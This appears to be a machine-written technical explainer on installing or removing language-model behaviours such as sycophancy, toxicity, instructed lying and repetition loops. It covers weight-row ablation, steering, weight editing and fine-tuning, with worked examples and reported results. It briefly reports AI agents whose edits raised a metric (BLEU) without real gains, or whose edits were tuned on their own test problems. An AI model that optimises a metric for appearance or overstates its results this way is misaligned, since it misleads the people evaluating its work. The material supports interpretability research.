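# Weight-row ablation, activation steering, representation edits and fine-tuning as ways to install or remove language model behaviours

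## Rows, neurons and directions inside a language model

Developers can change how a trained language model behaves without training a new one. They can delete some of its weights, add a vector to its internal activations while it generates text, edit its weights using measured activations, or train it a little further on chosen examples. Researchers use these techniques to remove a behaviour or install one that the model rarely shows. The usual targets are flattery of the user, toxic text, agreement with false claims, repetition loops and replies in the wrong language.

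Sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user at the expense of accuracy, is a useful running example. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (Chen, Ying and colleagues, 2026) illustrates it with a multiple-choice science question. The model correctly picks helium when given the question alone, but picks hydrogen when the prompt includes the sentence "I believe the answer is (B)". Models also switch from a correct answer to a wrong one when the user objects.

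Row ablation would set to zero a few weight rows that seem to contribute to giving in, with no training afterwards. Activation steering would add a vector during generation, without changing the weights, to push the activations away from those that precede giving in. A representation edit would use the same kind of vector to compute a permanent change to the weights. Fine-tuning, for instance by direct preference optimization (DPO), would train the model on pairs of replies in which the one that sticks with helium is marked as better.

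To see what any of these does, one has to know what a row is, and the answer depends on the matrix.

### The residual stream

A transformer, the architecture behind current language models, cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and holds one vector for each token position. Each layer computes something from that vector and adds the result back to it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, described this running sum, the residual stream, as a communication channel. It does no processing of its own, and layers affect one another only through it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, give the update for a layer made of an attention module and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP). In slightly simpler notation it is:

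h′ = h + Attn(h)

h″ = h′ + MLP(h′)

After the last layer, one more matrix converts the final vector into a score for every possible next token. The equations leave out normalisation, which gives each module a rescaled copy of the stream. A change to one coordinate therefore also slightly rescales the others for every later module.

In Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model that many of these studies use, the residual stream vector has 4,096 coordinates. The architecture gives no reason to expect any single coordinate to stand for something. Elhage and colleagues point out that rotating the whole stream, along with every matrix that reads from or writes to it, would produce a model with identical behaviour and different coordinates.

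Researchers therefore look for directions, which are unit vectors in the activation space. The dot product r·h measures how far an activation h lies along a direction r. In *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing*, Aamir and Bin Adil (2026) built a direction for the behaviour in the helium example. They took questions on which a model sometimes gave in to pushback and sometimes held firm, and averaged the difference between its activations in the two cases.

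### Attention heads

An attention module contains several heads that run in parallel, and it sums their outputs. Each head brings information from earlier tokens to the current one. For the current position t and an earlier position s, it computes a query q = W_Q h_t, a key k = W_K h_s and a value v = W_V h_s. The score q·k/√d_head, where d_head is the dimension of these vectors, measures how relevant s is to t. A softmax turns the scores into positive weights that add up to one. The head averages the values using those weights, and the matrix W_O maps the average back into the residual stream.

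Queries and keys determine where a head attends, and values determine what information it carries. Chen and colleagues observed both in Llama-3.1-8B. From around layer 12, a small set of heads carries the user's stated opinion to the last token's position. The heads that retrieve an answer act from layer 17 onwards, and by then the answer they retrieve is hydrogen.

One row of W_Q produces one number in the query. Deleting it drops one term from every dot product q·k, which changes the attention pattern but not the values. In standard dot-product attention, deleting the matching row of W_K drops the same term. However, Llama and most recent models encode position by rotating pairs of query and key coordinates before taking the dot product. Each query coordinate is then multiplied by both key coordinates in its pair, so the two deletions have different effects. A row of W_V produces one number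 in the value vector. Deleting it leaves the head's attention pattern unchanged and removes one coordinate from the values the head combines.

A head still produces output after all its query rows are deleted. Without biases, every attention score becomes zero, so the softmax spreads attention evenly over the available tokens and the head outputs the average of their values. To stop this output, it is necessary to delete the head's value rows or the columns of W_O that it uses. In Llama 3, groups of heads share one set of keys and values, so a row of W_K or W_V belongs to several heads.

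### Neurons in the gated MLP

The MLP works on one token position at a time. Llama, Gemma and Qwen all use a gated version, which Adila, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts*, write as

MLP(x) = W_d(φ(W_g x) ⊙ W_u x)

Here x is the residual stream as the MLP receives it, φ is a fixed nonlinear function that acts on each entry separately, and ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. The subscripts stand for gate, up and down. A neuron is one hidden unit of this layer. Neuron j owns a row g_j of W_g, a row u_j of W_u and a column d_j of W_d, and its activation is

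m_j = φ(g_j·x)(u_j·x)

The MLP's output is the sum of m_j d_j over all neurons. Each neuron reads the stream along two directions and writes along one.

In this form, zeroing u_j makes the second factor zero. Zeroing g_j makes the first factor φ(0), which is zero for SiLU and GELU, the two functions in common use. Zeroing d_j leaves the activation in place but stops it from reaching the stream. All three deletions give exactly the same model if φ(0) = 0 and the layer has no bias terms.

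Zeroing a neuron's gate row brings its activation to 0 only if φ(0) = 0. The original gated unit, which *GLU Variants Improve Transformer* (Shazeer, 2020) lists beside the newer variants, doesn't meet this condition because its φ is a sigmoid, and the sigmoid of zero is one half. Suppose g_j·x = 2 and u_j·x = 3. Zeroing the gate row reduces a SiLU neuron's activation from about 5.3 to 0, but reduces a sigmoid neuron's activation only from about 2.6 to 1.5. Biases cause similar trouble, since zeroing a row leaves its bias unchanged.

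Row i of W_d, by contrast, holds one weight from every neuron in the layer (14,336 of them in Llama-3.1-8B) and computes coordinate i of the output. Deleting the row leaves every neuron active and removes only the MLP output's component along that coordinate axis. Attention modules and other layers still write to the coordinate. For the reason Elhage and colleagues gave, there is little cause to expect a behaviour to lie along such an axis.

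A neuron is a better candidate for a meaningful unit, because φ acts on each one separately and a rotation would change the computation. But Barez and colleagues review work in which single neurons respond strongly to several apparently unrelated concepts, so silencing one may affect more than the target. Researchers disagree about how common such neurons are.

With d for the length of the residual vector and d_mlp for the number of neurons in a layer, the deletions are as follows.

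| Matrix | Shape (outputs × inputs) | Effect of deleting one row |
| --- | --- | --- |
| W_Q, W_K | d_head × d | Changes where the head attends |
| W_V | d_head × d | Removes one coordinate from what the head carries |
| W_O | d × d_head | The head adds nothing to one residual coordinate |
| W_g | d_mlp × d | Silences one neuron, if φ(0) = 0 and there is no bias |
| W_u | d_mlp × d | Silences one neuron, if there is no bias |
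| W_d | d × d_mlp | The MLP adds nothing to one residual coordinate |

### When a row is a column

The table holds only for matrices with one row per output and one column per input. PyTorch, the library in which most open models run, stores the weights of a linear layer that way, but the Hugging Face code for GPT-2 does not. According to documentation quoted in the forum thread *Some clarification on Conv1D*, its Conv1D layer works like a linear layer with the weights transposed.

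Papers differ in the same way. Shazeer writes xW where others write Wx, so a neuron's gate weights form a column. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses the same layout but calls a neuron's input weights a row of the input matrix, although the shapes it lists make them a column. Someone who followed that wording and zeroed a row would cut every neuron in the layer off from one residual coordinate without silencing any of them.

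Checking the shape usually catches the mistake, but not when the matrix is square, like the full query matrix of Llama-3.1-8B, which is 4,096 by 4,096 with all heads stacked. For a square matrix, the safe test is to zero one candidate row and see whether exactly one output changes.

Deleting units smaller than a row can also change a model's behaviour. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, reduced sycophancy in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B by zeroing 1,000 individual weights in each model, fewer than one row of a projection matrix contains.

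### What counts as installing or removing a behaviour

An edit removes a behaviour if it brings the behaviour's rate well below the unedited model's on held-out prompts (prompts not used to construct the edit), and installs one if it brings the rate well above. For example, an edit that makes a model answer most English questions in French installs a language choice. There is no agreed threshold for "well". When Aamir and Bin Adil took their capitulation direction out of Qwen2.5-7B, the model gave up correct answers on 13.0% of held-out trials, down from 17.8%. The 95% interval for the change, from −8.3 to −1.2 percentage points, excludes zero, but most of the behaviour remained, so it is better described as reduced than removed.

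The behaviour rate itself is the share of test prompts on which the behaviour occurs. For toxicity it might be the share of continuations that a classifier flags. For capitulation the usual measure is the flip rate, which *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026) defines as a conditional probability:

flip rate = Pr(second answer commits to something wrong | first answer correct)

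The two small models in that study flipped on 41.8% and 43.1% of such trials. The same pushback moved them from a wrong answer to the right one only 12.5% and 14.0% of the time.

Other papers define "flip" differently, so their numbers are not interchangeable. Shapira and colleagues count any change of answer after a cue from the user or another source. Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, also count changes in either direction, then subtract the rate at which the model changes its answer when they delete the user's objection and ask again. The subtraction matters because models sometimes change their answers even without an objection. For Claude Haiku 4.5, this background rate reached 26% in one condition.

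The wording of the objection matters at least as much. Huang and Zhang found that, on moral questions, a fairly confident opposing opinion raised GPT-5 mini's flip rate by 38.1 points, while a hedged challenge raised it by only 4.7. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the hedged challenge had the larger effect, raising the rate by 21.7 points compared with 13.1 for the confident opinion. Chen and colleagues found that of the ten early heads that matter most when the user names a wrong answer, only four are also in the top ten when the user just asks "Are you sure?". An edit that works on one wording could easily fail on the other.

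A low rate of agreement with users can also be a fault. Shapira and colleagues report that Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's suggested answer 21% of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 78%. Half the suggestions in that test were correct, yet Opus adopted only 27% even when they came from a source described as trustworthy, compared with 98% for Sonnet. Part of Opus's apparent resistance to flattery is therefore reluctance to update. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues, 2025) treats false agreement, genuine agreement and praise as separate behaviours, each of which needs its own rate.

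Small differences in rate are also somewhat suspect. Aamir and Bin Adil used a language model to grade the answers, and its grades matched those of a human annotator, one of the authors, on 81.0% of 200 sampled trials. Running the tested model at lower numerical precision changed about one label in ten.

### Measuring the damage

An edit that leaves a model producing only broken text also removes flattery, so a behaviour rate is hard to interpret without some measure of what else the edit changed.

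Perplexity measures how well a model predicts ordinary text. It is the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token. A model that gives every token of a passage a probability of one tenth has a perplexity of 10, and if an edit halves those probabilities, the perplexity rises to 20.

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares the edited model directly with the original. With p for the original next-token probabilities and q for the edited ones, it is the sum of p log(p/q) over all possible tokens, usually averaged over many positions. If the original model splits its probability evenly between two tokens and the edited one splits it 90 to 10, the divergence is about 0.51. KL measures the size of a change but not its kind. *Gotta Catch them all* (2026), a study of sycophancy, zeroed heads one at a time. On one type of prompt, zeroing head 1 of layer 22 changed the output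 by 0.018 and zeroing head 10 changed it by only 0.005, yet head 10 was far more specific to sycophancy.

Judged fluency is a rating of grammar and coherence by a person or another model, such as an average score out of five before and after the edit. Quick automatic tests can replace part of this rating. Aamir and Bin Adil looked for repeated five-token sequences and found repetition loops in 13.3% of Llama-3.1-8B's replies, both with and without the edit. The loops came from their intervention software, since ordinary inference on the same weights produced them less than 1% of the time. A fluency score therefore needs a baseline from the unedited model run on the same software.

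Researchers usually measure utility, meaning performance on tasks unrelated to the target behaviour, by benchmark accuracy, the share of correct answers on standard tests. *THESIS-MoE* (2026) covers models whose layers choose among several MLPs, called experts. Steering that choice away from the experts associated with the user's beliefs reduced sycophancy by 23% to 41%, but it also cut accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, to between 68% and 85% of its original level.

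Refusals and unreadable answers can distort both accuracy and behaviour rates. *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026) addresses this in one of its tests by selecting only from versions of the model that give a readable answer, both with and without the user's opinion in the prompt, on at least 90% of the items.

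## Ablating weight rows in one pass

Row ablation is a crude way to edit a model's weights, and it doesn't require gradients. The method runs the model on a few dozen prompts, ranks its weight rows by how strongly they respond when the behaviour occurs, and sets the top-ranked rows to zero.

A matrix with three rows and two columns is enough to show what a deletion does. Let W have rows (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), and let x = (1, 2). Then

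Wx = (1, 2, 3)

Deleting the third row gives (1, 2, 0). The other two outputs don't change, because each row computes only its own output. Deleting the second column removes the input's second coordinate from every row's computation and gives (1, 0, 1). Zeroing only the weight in the third row and second column gives (1, 2, 1). Published edits use all three kinds of deletion, and many papers call them all pruning.

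### The procedure

Suppose the aim is to stop Llama-3.1-8B from giving in to pushback, as in the helium example, by silencing neurons in its MLPs.

1. Collect prompts on which the model gives in and matched prompts on which it holds firm. Set some of each aside for testing.
2. Run the model on the rest and record the activation m_j of every neuron at every token.
3. Score each neuron, so that the ones that are more active when the model gives in score higher.
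4. Choose a budget, meaning how many neurons to delete.
5. Set the gate and up rows of the top-scoring neurons to zero, all at once.
6. Measure the flip rate on the prompts set aside, along with perplexity and accuracy on unrelated tasks.

The matching in step 1 matters because the scores pick up any difference between the two sets of prompts, including irrelevant ones such as length, which is easy to miss. In *Resisting Harmful Instructions through Training-Free Weight Editing*, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny, Yang and colleagues (2026) compared questions with an instruction to answer falsely (14–19 tokens) to questions with an instruction to answer truthfully (12 tokens). Their score uses a norm that grows with the number of tokens, so length alone could have raised it by a factor of up to 1.26. They required a factor of 2.7, well above that, before counting a difference.

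The choice of tokens to average over in step 2 affects the result. In *Scalpel and Brush*, Koltcov, Ignatenko and colleagues (2026) had an AI agent prune neurons from Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct, a small mathematics model. In one run, the agent averaged activations over the full text of the model's own answers, then deleted the least important 20% of neurons in every layer. The pruned model solved 70% of a set of second-order differential equations, down from 88% before pruning. A standard scoring method with different calibration picked largely the same neurons (the Jaccard index, which is the size of the overlap divided by the size of the union, was 80%), but the model pruned that way solved only 44%.

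Step 4 can go wrong in the same model because its activations grow about tenfold from the early layers to the late ones, so raw scores from different layers are not comparable. When the agent ranked all neurons together and marked the lowest 30% for deletion, it marked 98% of the neurons in the first four layers. Selecting the highest scores would presumably favour the last layers. Ranking neurons within each layer avoids this problem, but someone then has to decide how many to delete from each layer.

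Steps 3 to 5 can also run in a loop that deletes a small share of the rows, records the activations again and rescores before deleting more. *Dissecting Language Models* (Pochinkov and Schoots, 2024) compared the loop with a single pass and found the loop slightly better. One possible reason is that other parts of a model can take over the work of a deleted part, and a single pass can't account for this because it computes all its scores before deleting anything.

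### Scoring the rows

The simplest score is a difference of mean activations:

s_j = (mean of m_j on behaviour prompts) − (mean of m_j on matched prompts)

Activations in a gated MLP can be negative. A neuron that averages −3 when the model gives in and 0 otherwise scores −3 and falls to the bottom of the ranking, even though deleting it would change the MLP's output as much as deleting a neuron that averages +3. Ranking by the absolute value of the difference fixes this.

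Pochinkov and Schoots used a ratio instead. They call the data that show the unwanted ability the forget set, and the data on which performance should survive the retain set. They first measure a neuron's importance I(D, j) on a dataset D in one of four ways:

- I_abs, the mean of |m_j|
- I_rms, the square root of the mean of m_j²
- I_std, the standard deviation of m_j
- I_freq, the share of inputs on which m_j is positive

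The score is then

s_j = I(D_forget, j) / (I(D_retain, j) + ε)

where ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. A ratio doesn't depend on the overall scale of a layer's activations, which removes the problem of comparing layers. But it can promote neurons that barely do anything. If ε is tiny, a neuron that averages 0.01 on the forget set and 0.001 on the retain set outranks one that averages 5 and 1. I_abs gave the most reliable results in their tests. In some models the choice among the four hardly mattered, and in others it mattered a good deal.

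Both rules look only at outputs. Wanda, which Sun and colleagues introduced in 2024 for shrinking models, scores each individual weight by its size and by how active its input is:

s_ij = |W_ij| · ‖x_j‖

Here ‖x_j‖ is the norm of input coordinate j over all tokens in the sample. Shrinking a model means deleting the weights with the lowest scores, while removing a behaviour means deleting those with the highest. A row's score is the sum of the scores of its weights. By the triangle inequality, the norm of the row's output over those tokens is at most this sum, so the sum is an upper bound on how much output deleting the row could remove. This bound can be far too high. For example, a row (1, −1) with input (2, 2) has a score of 4 but an output of 0.

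On its own, Wanda finds weights that matter for the behaviour prompts, and most of those matter for everything else too. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues therefore replaced the norm with a contrast between two sets of prompts:

s_ij = |W_ij| · c_j

c_j = v·n_j^F − (1 − v)·n_j^T, with v = r/(1 + r)

n_j^F is the average norm of input coordinate j over prompts that ask for the unwanted behaviour, and n_j^T is the same average over prompts that ask for the desirable alternative. The contrast c_j is positive only if n_j^F exceeds n_j^T/r. With their default for falsehoods, r = 0.37, a coordinate has to be about 2.7 times as active under instructions to answer falsely.

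These rules can give different results even on the three-row matrix. Suppose x = (1, 2) comes from a prompt with the behaviour and x = (1, 0) from a matched prompt without it. The outputs are then (1, 2, 3) and (1, 0, 1), and the rows score as follows.

| Rule | Row 1 | Row 2 | Row 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Difference of means | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Forget-to-retain ratio | 1 | very large | 3 |
| Wanda on the behaviour prompt, summed over the row | 1 | 2 | 3 |
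| Contrastive Wanda with r = 0.37, summed over the row | −0.46 | 0.54 | 0.08 |

Plain Wanda would delete row 3, which has the largest output but is active on the ordinary prompt. The ratio and the contrastive rule would delete row 2, which is inactive on that prompt. The difference of means gives the two rows the same score.

Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues apply their score to single weights. The two weights in column 2 tie for the highest score, 0.54. Deleting both changes the output from (1, 2, 3) to (1, 0, 1), which is exactly the output for the ordinary prompt. No deletion of whole rows can achieve this. Since c_j is the same for every weight in a column, the rule will tend to pick weights from the same few columns. It therefore mostly removes the inputs that distinguish the two kinds of prompt, whereas row ablation removes outputs.

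The neuron scores so far do not account for what a neuron writes to the residual stream. A very active neuron contributes little if its output column d_j is tiny. In another of Koltcov and colleagues' runs, the agent corrected for this by ranking neurons by the mean of m_j² times ‖d_j‖². A high score under any of these rules shows only that a neuron is active when the behaviour occurs, not that it causes the behaviour.

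### What to put in place of a deleted row

Setting an output to zero is one way to remove the information it carries. Li, Davies and Nadeau (2023), in *Circuit Breaking*, distinguish zero ablation from mean ablation, which replaces a component's output with its average over a reference dataset. A third option, resampling, inserts the component's value on another input. In the small example, zero ablation of the third row gives (1, 2, 0). The mean of the third output over the two inputs is 2, so mean ablation gives (1, 2, 2). Resampling from the ordinary prompt gives (1, 2, 1).

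Replacing an output with zero can be the most disruptive of the three options. The third output is 1 on the ordinary prompt and 3 on the other, so zero lies outside that range. Later layers then receive a value they rarely or never receive otherwise, and this alone may make the model worse. Mean ablation keeps the constant part of the output and removes only the variation between inputs.

Pochinkov and Schoots still used zero because neuron activations in the MLPs they studied cluster around it. They treated zero as the value a neuron has when it carries no signal. The case for zero is weaker in the attention heads they studied, where most value coordinates also peak at zero but many have heavy tails or a second peak.

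Mean ablation can also be made permanent in the weights. For a linear layer, this means zeroing the row and setting its bias to the mean output. For a gated neuron, it means silencing the neuron and adding its mean activation times d_j to the MLP's output as a constant. Llama's MLPs have no bias terms, so the constant would need a new parameter. Resampling needs a different value each time, which fixed weights can't supply, so it is used to test a component while the model runs.

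Li and colleagues tried both zero and mean ablation to reduce toxic text in GPT-2 Small. Their search selected 12 cuts with zero ablation and 84 with mean ablation, and the 84 cuts reduced toxicity more. But they also gave the toxic examples a slightly lower weight in the mean-ablation search, so the type of ablation may not explain the whole difference.

### What published edits delete

Studies of this kind seldom only delete whole rows. In the most discussed recent case, which goes well beyond deletion, Takehi, Teoh and colleagues (2026) had GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, edit the weights of a much smaller model (*Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*). Hu, Tang and colleagues (2026) repeated the exercise with more tasks in *Exploring Weight-Space Programming*.

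| Study | Unit | Change |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pochinkov and Schoots | Neurons (a row of the input matrix and a column of the output matrix); in attention, value coordinates or whole heads | Set to zero |
| Koltcov and colleagues, pruning task | Neurons (gate row, up row and down column) | Set to zero |
| Li and colleagues | Connections between heads and MLPs | Cut while the model runs, with no change to the weights |
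| Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues | Single weights, 4% of each attention and MLP matrix | Shrunk, deleted or reversed in sign |
| Takehi and colleagues | 64 columns of W_d in each of two layers | Component along one direction reversed |
| Hu and colleagues, best mathematics run | One column of W_d | New values computed by Astra |

### Whole neurons

Pochinkov and Schoots used the procedure closest to the one above. They removed the ability to write code from models from before the gated MLP became standard, including Meta's OPT and EleutherAI's Pythia, with up to about 7 billion parameters. The forget set was code from GitHub, and the retain set was the Pile, a large collection of general text, with most of the code filtered out. They deleted 2% of the MLP neurons at a time, rescoring after each step, until none were left.

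In the largest OPT model, ablation could cut next-token accuracy on code by about 35% with a 5% loss on general text, or by around 80% with a 20% loss. It could also raise perplexity on code 64-fold while doubling it on the Pile. The neurons therefore specialise, but only partly, and removing more of the model's coding ability does more damage to its general performance.

They also compared ablating MLP neurons with ablating parts of attention, measuring each method by the largest gap it reached between the two accuracy losses. In OPT-1.3B, the gap was 59.6 points for MLP neurons and 28.4 for coordinates inside attention heads. In Pythia-1.4B, the gaps were nearly equal, at 46.2 and 46.6. Deleting entire heads worked worse than either.

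Code is probably an easy target, since it looks unlike most other text. Removing Python while keeping other programming languages was harder. Sycophancy would probably be harder still to remove selectively, because a sycophantic reply uses the same vocabulary and grammar as an honest one.

Koltcov and colleagues tested how many neurons a model can lose before its performance drops, and found that this depends heavily on which neurons are deleted. Deleting a random 5% of the neurons in each layer cut correct solutions to the second-order equations from 88% to 48%, and deleting a random 20% cut them to zero. Accuracy fell only to 58% when the 5% were those with the lowest Wanda scores, and to 82% when they were chosen using a gradient-based estimate of each neuron's effect on the loss.

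The agent, a DeepSeek model with full access to the weights and up to 50 test runs, did much better. It had to keep BLEU, a measure of how closely the written answer matches a reference, within 0.01 of the original for every type of equation. In two of three attempts, it removed 12.5% and 15% of all MLP neurons while the edited model still solved 86% and 84% of those equations. Each deletion removed more than 30,000 neurons, but only 86 were common to both, and one deletion was mainly in the last layers while the other was mainly in the first. Many quite different sets of neurons are therefore nearly dispensable for this task.

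The third attempt removed 22% and met the BLEU limit on the agent's test problems. On one set of problems the agent had never seen, the BLEU loss was 0.013, which exceeded the limit, and correct solutions fell from 81% for the original model to 68%. The agent had kept the version that scored best on its test problems, and some of that score was luck. Row ablation results can be inflated in the same way when someone tunes the budget and reports the result on the same prompts.

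### Connections between components

A neuron or head that contributes to toxic text may also be useful elsewhere, so Li and colleagues tried cutting the connection between two components while leaving both in place. Each component's input is the sum of all earlier outputs, so GPT-2 Small can be represented as a graph with a separate link from each head and MLP to each later one. The graph has 158 nodes and 11,611 links. Cutting a link removes one component's output from the input of one later component but leaves it in the inputs of the others. Zeroing a row of W_O can't be this selective, because it affects the input to every later layer.

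They gave each link a number between 0 and 1 instead of scoring it by activation. They trained these numbers by gradient descent with the model's own weights frozen, so the method is a kind of training. The objective rewarded low loss on ordinary web text, high loss on toxic posts from the forum 4chan, and few cuts, with the reward for few cuts growing as training went on. At the end, they rounded each number to decide whether to keep or cut the link.

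Twelve cuts lowered the average toxicity of the model's continuations of toxic prompts from about 0.45 to 0.33, on a classifier's scale from 0 to 1. On the prompts that had produced the most toxic text, toxicity fell from 0.944 to 0.567. Loss on ordinary text rose only slightly, from 4.264 to 4.280. Mean-ablating the 84 links lowered toxicity on the worst prompts to 0.441.

Fine-tuning on a similar objective removed far more toxicity, lowering the average score to 0.009, and barely changed loss on ordinary text. But when ordinary text followed toxic text, the fine-tuned model's loss rose from 4.617 to 7.402, while the model with twelve cuts stayed at 4.623. The cuts did little damage, but they reduced toxicity without removing it, and the score on the worst prompts was still 0.567. GPT-2 Small is also a 12-layer model from 2019, and a modern model would have far more links to search.

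### Single weights

The October 2026 edit by Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues is a better guide to what is possible with current models. It targets two things a model does when told to: stating falsehoods and producing sexist answers. Neither is sycophancy, but the first resembles false agreement because the model gives an answer it would reject if asked plainly. The benchmarks count a reply as a lie only if it contradicts what the unedited model says when asked directly.

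The falsehood experiments used 25 general-knowledge questions, each paired with an instruction to answer falsely and one to answer truthfully. For some models, true/false statements were added to these questions or replaced them. The weights were scored with the contrastive rule, and the top 4% in every attention and MLP matrix were multiplied by a single factor, chosen for each model on validation data. A factor of 0 deletes the weights. The options ranged from 0.75, which shrinks the weights slightly, to −0.25, which reverses their sign.

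They compared one-pass ablation with three alternatives on five small models, including Llama-3.1-8B: activation steering built from the same questions, a system prompt asking for honesty (or fairness, in the sexism test), and an older rule. The older rule ranks the weights separately under each instruction and edits those that reach the top of one list but not the other. The first two rows of the table give the average share of honest answers, where higher is better, and the last gives the share of sexist answers, where lower is better.

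| Test | Unedited | Prompt | Steering | Older rule | Contrastive edit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LIARS' BENCH, honest | 63.0% | 77.4% | 78.7% | 76.6% | 84.9% |
| AI Liar, honest | 54.5% | 53.8% | 74.8% | 72.3% | 79.4% |
| Instructed sexism, sexist | 57.9% | 30.2% | 50.9% | no average | 24.3% |

On both honesty tests, the edit's lead over the best alternative was statistically significant for three of the five models. The gains varied widely between models. On LIARS' BENCH, Llama-3.1-8B rose from 31.0% honest to 87.7%, while Falcon3-3B rose from 80.9% to 90.8%. For sexism, adding the fairness prompt to the edited models lowered the rate further, to 11.9%. Anyone who controls the prompt can delete a system prompt, but doing so leaves an edit to the weights in place.

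A setting qualified only if it met limits on lost utility that were set in advance. Perplexity on WikiText-2, a standard sample of Wikipedia text, had to stay below 1.15 times the original. Honesty on control questions with an instruction to be honest had to drop by less than 5 points. For sexism, there was also a limit on the loss of helpfulness on harmless questions. The older rule has no average in the last row because none of its settings for Falcon3-3B passed these checks. A perplexity increase of up to 15% still makes the model worse, and a developer might not accept it for a general-purpose model.

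### Edits that another model chooses

Takehi and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had Astra do the whole job. The target was Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small open model that, according to its documentation, tends to fall into repetition loops. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, 93% of its answers hit the 32,768-token limit without reaching a result. Astra could analyse and edit the weights in Python and run up to 50 forward passes, each on a batch of texts, but it could not train anything.

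Barry (2026), in *Can a Linear Program Do Weight-Space Programming?*, reconstructed the edit from Astra's published logs. Astra composed four short passages of productive reasoning and, for each one, a counterpart that gets stuck repeating itself. It ran all eight through the model and subtracted the average residual stream vector of the productive texts from that of the looping ones. The result, scaled to length one, is a loop direction u. In layers 15 and 19, it then picked the 64 neurons that wrote most strongly along u on looping text and changed their output columns:

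d_j → d_j − α(u·d_j)u

Setting α = 1 removes a column's component along u and leaves the rest unchanged. Astra chose α = 6, which reverses the component's sign and makes it five times as large, so these neurons push the model away from looping whenever they are active.

The edit changed 0.016% of the weights. Accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 7.9% to 48.1%, and the share of answers that hit the token limit fell to 33.1%. The score on IFEval, a test of instruction following, rose from 21.0% to 62.3%.

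Deletion accounts for only part of the improvement. On the problems Astra used for its own tests, the unedited model scored about 9%. Removing the component along u from every column in the two layers gave 33%, and the final edit gave 55%. Koltcov and colleagues objected that the experiment had no comparison with random edits of the same size. The logs contain a related control, an edit along a random direction, which scored 12.5%. This is some evidence that the direction matters, although Barry's summary doesn't say how many columns the random edit changed.

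Koltcov and colleagues ran a fuller version of that check on their own model. They told their agent to raise BLEU on differential equations with an edit no larger than Astra's. The agent succeeded in all three attempts, while random edits of the same shape moved BLEU by less than 0.009. Its edits raised BLEU by making the model write answers in the notation of the reference solutions, but the model solved no more equations than before. One of the three edits comes closest in this work to a pure row edit. It changed two rows of the matrix that scores the next token, each belonging to a token of mathematical notation. A row's meaning is obvious in that matrix, unlike in W_d, because each row corresponds to one token.

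Something similar holds for the gain in mathematics. Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026), in *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, relay Pyke's criticism that Astra's edit stops the loops without making the model any better at mathematics, and that the gain shrinks sharply under other sampling settings. Takehi and colleagues' own second test, on Gemma 3 270M, an even smaller model that seldom loops, supports the first point. Astra raised its MATH-500 score from 6.8% to 7.7% at best, according to IT之家's *MIT 研究者提出「权重空间编程」*, a Chinese news report. The edit could remove an obstacle to using mathematical ability a model already had, but Gemma had no such hidden ability.

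It's also doubtful that the edit required a frontier model. Barry chose the columns and amounts with a linear program, which finds the smallest change that pushes looping tokens away from u and leaves productive ones nearly unchanged. Using Astra's direction, it needed only 8 columns per layer and scored 51.7% on MATH-500, against 50.9% for Astra's edit in the same test. With a direction found by a simple repetition detector, it scored 47.8%. The linear program takes a couple of minutes, whereas Astra spent about eight hours on that part of the search. ZhiW (2026), in *A closer look at “Sparks of Weight-Space Programming”*, goes further and argues that the edit is activation steering written into the weights. On that account, Astra did well to build its direction from short invented texts, which worked much better than the model's real answers.

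Hu and colleagues tested how dependable this kind of editing is by having Astra run 16 separate searches on Qwen3.5-0.8B and Qwen3.5-9B. The best mathematics edit for the 0.8B model changed 1,023 values in one column of W_d in layer 23 (the output weights of a single neuron) and raised accuracy on MATH-500 by 29.45 points. Two other searches with the same goal also edited this matrix. One changed about a million values and gained 5.00 points, and the other changed nearly two million and gained 27.30. The number of weights an edit changes is evidently a poor predictor of how well it will work.

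Astra kept the original weights in six of the 16 searches. For the 9-billion-parameter model, it found an edit that raised mathematics accuracy on its development problems by 29.69 points, from 54.69%. On MATH-500, where the original model already scored 97.70%, the same edit lowered accuracy by 0.35 points. *WeightBench* (2026), a benchmark for this kind of editing, likewise found that current models lack the precision to patch large language models without severe collateral damage.

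## Whether deletion can install a behaviour as well as remove one

Most of the deletions above aim to take something out of a model, such as toxic text or the ability to write code. It is less obvious whether deleting rows can also give a model a behaviour it rarely shows. A simple argument suggests that it can, but only within limits:

1. Deletion adds no information to a model.
2. So if a behaviour appears after a deletion, the rest of the model could already produce it, and the deleted part was holding it back.
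3. So row ablation can install only suppressed behaviours.

The conclusion is roughly right for small edits, but the first premise isn't strictly true, and the second has exceptions because some deletions break a computation and leave errors that look like a new behaviour.

### Whether deletion adds information

Deletion doesn't change the weights that remain, but the choice of rows carries some information. Qwen3.5-2B has about 147,000 MLP neurons, so there are about 2^282 ways to choose 20 of them. Specifying one set therefore takes about 282 bits, as much as 35 characters of plain text. That is far too little to encode the grammar of French, so if deleting 20 neurons made a model answer in French, the remaining weights must already have encoded the language.

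Larger deletions can add much more. Ramanujan and colleagues showed in 2020 that a large image-recognition network with random weights contains a smaller network that works about as well as a trained one. They found it by leaving the weights untrained and learning only which ones to delete. The smaller network's ability to recognise photographs seems to come from the choice of deletions, rather than from a suppressed ability in the random network.

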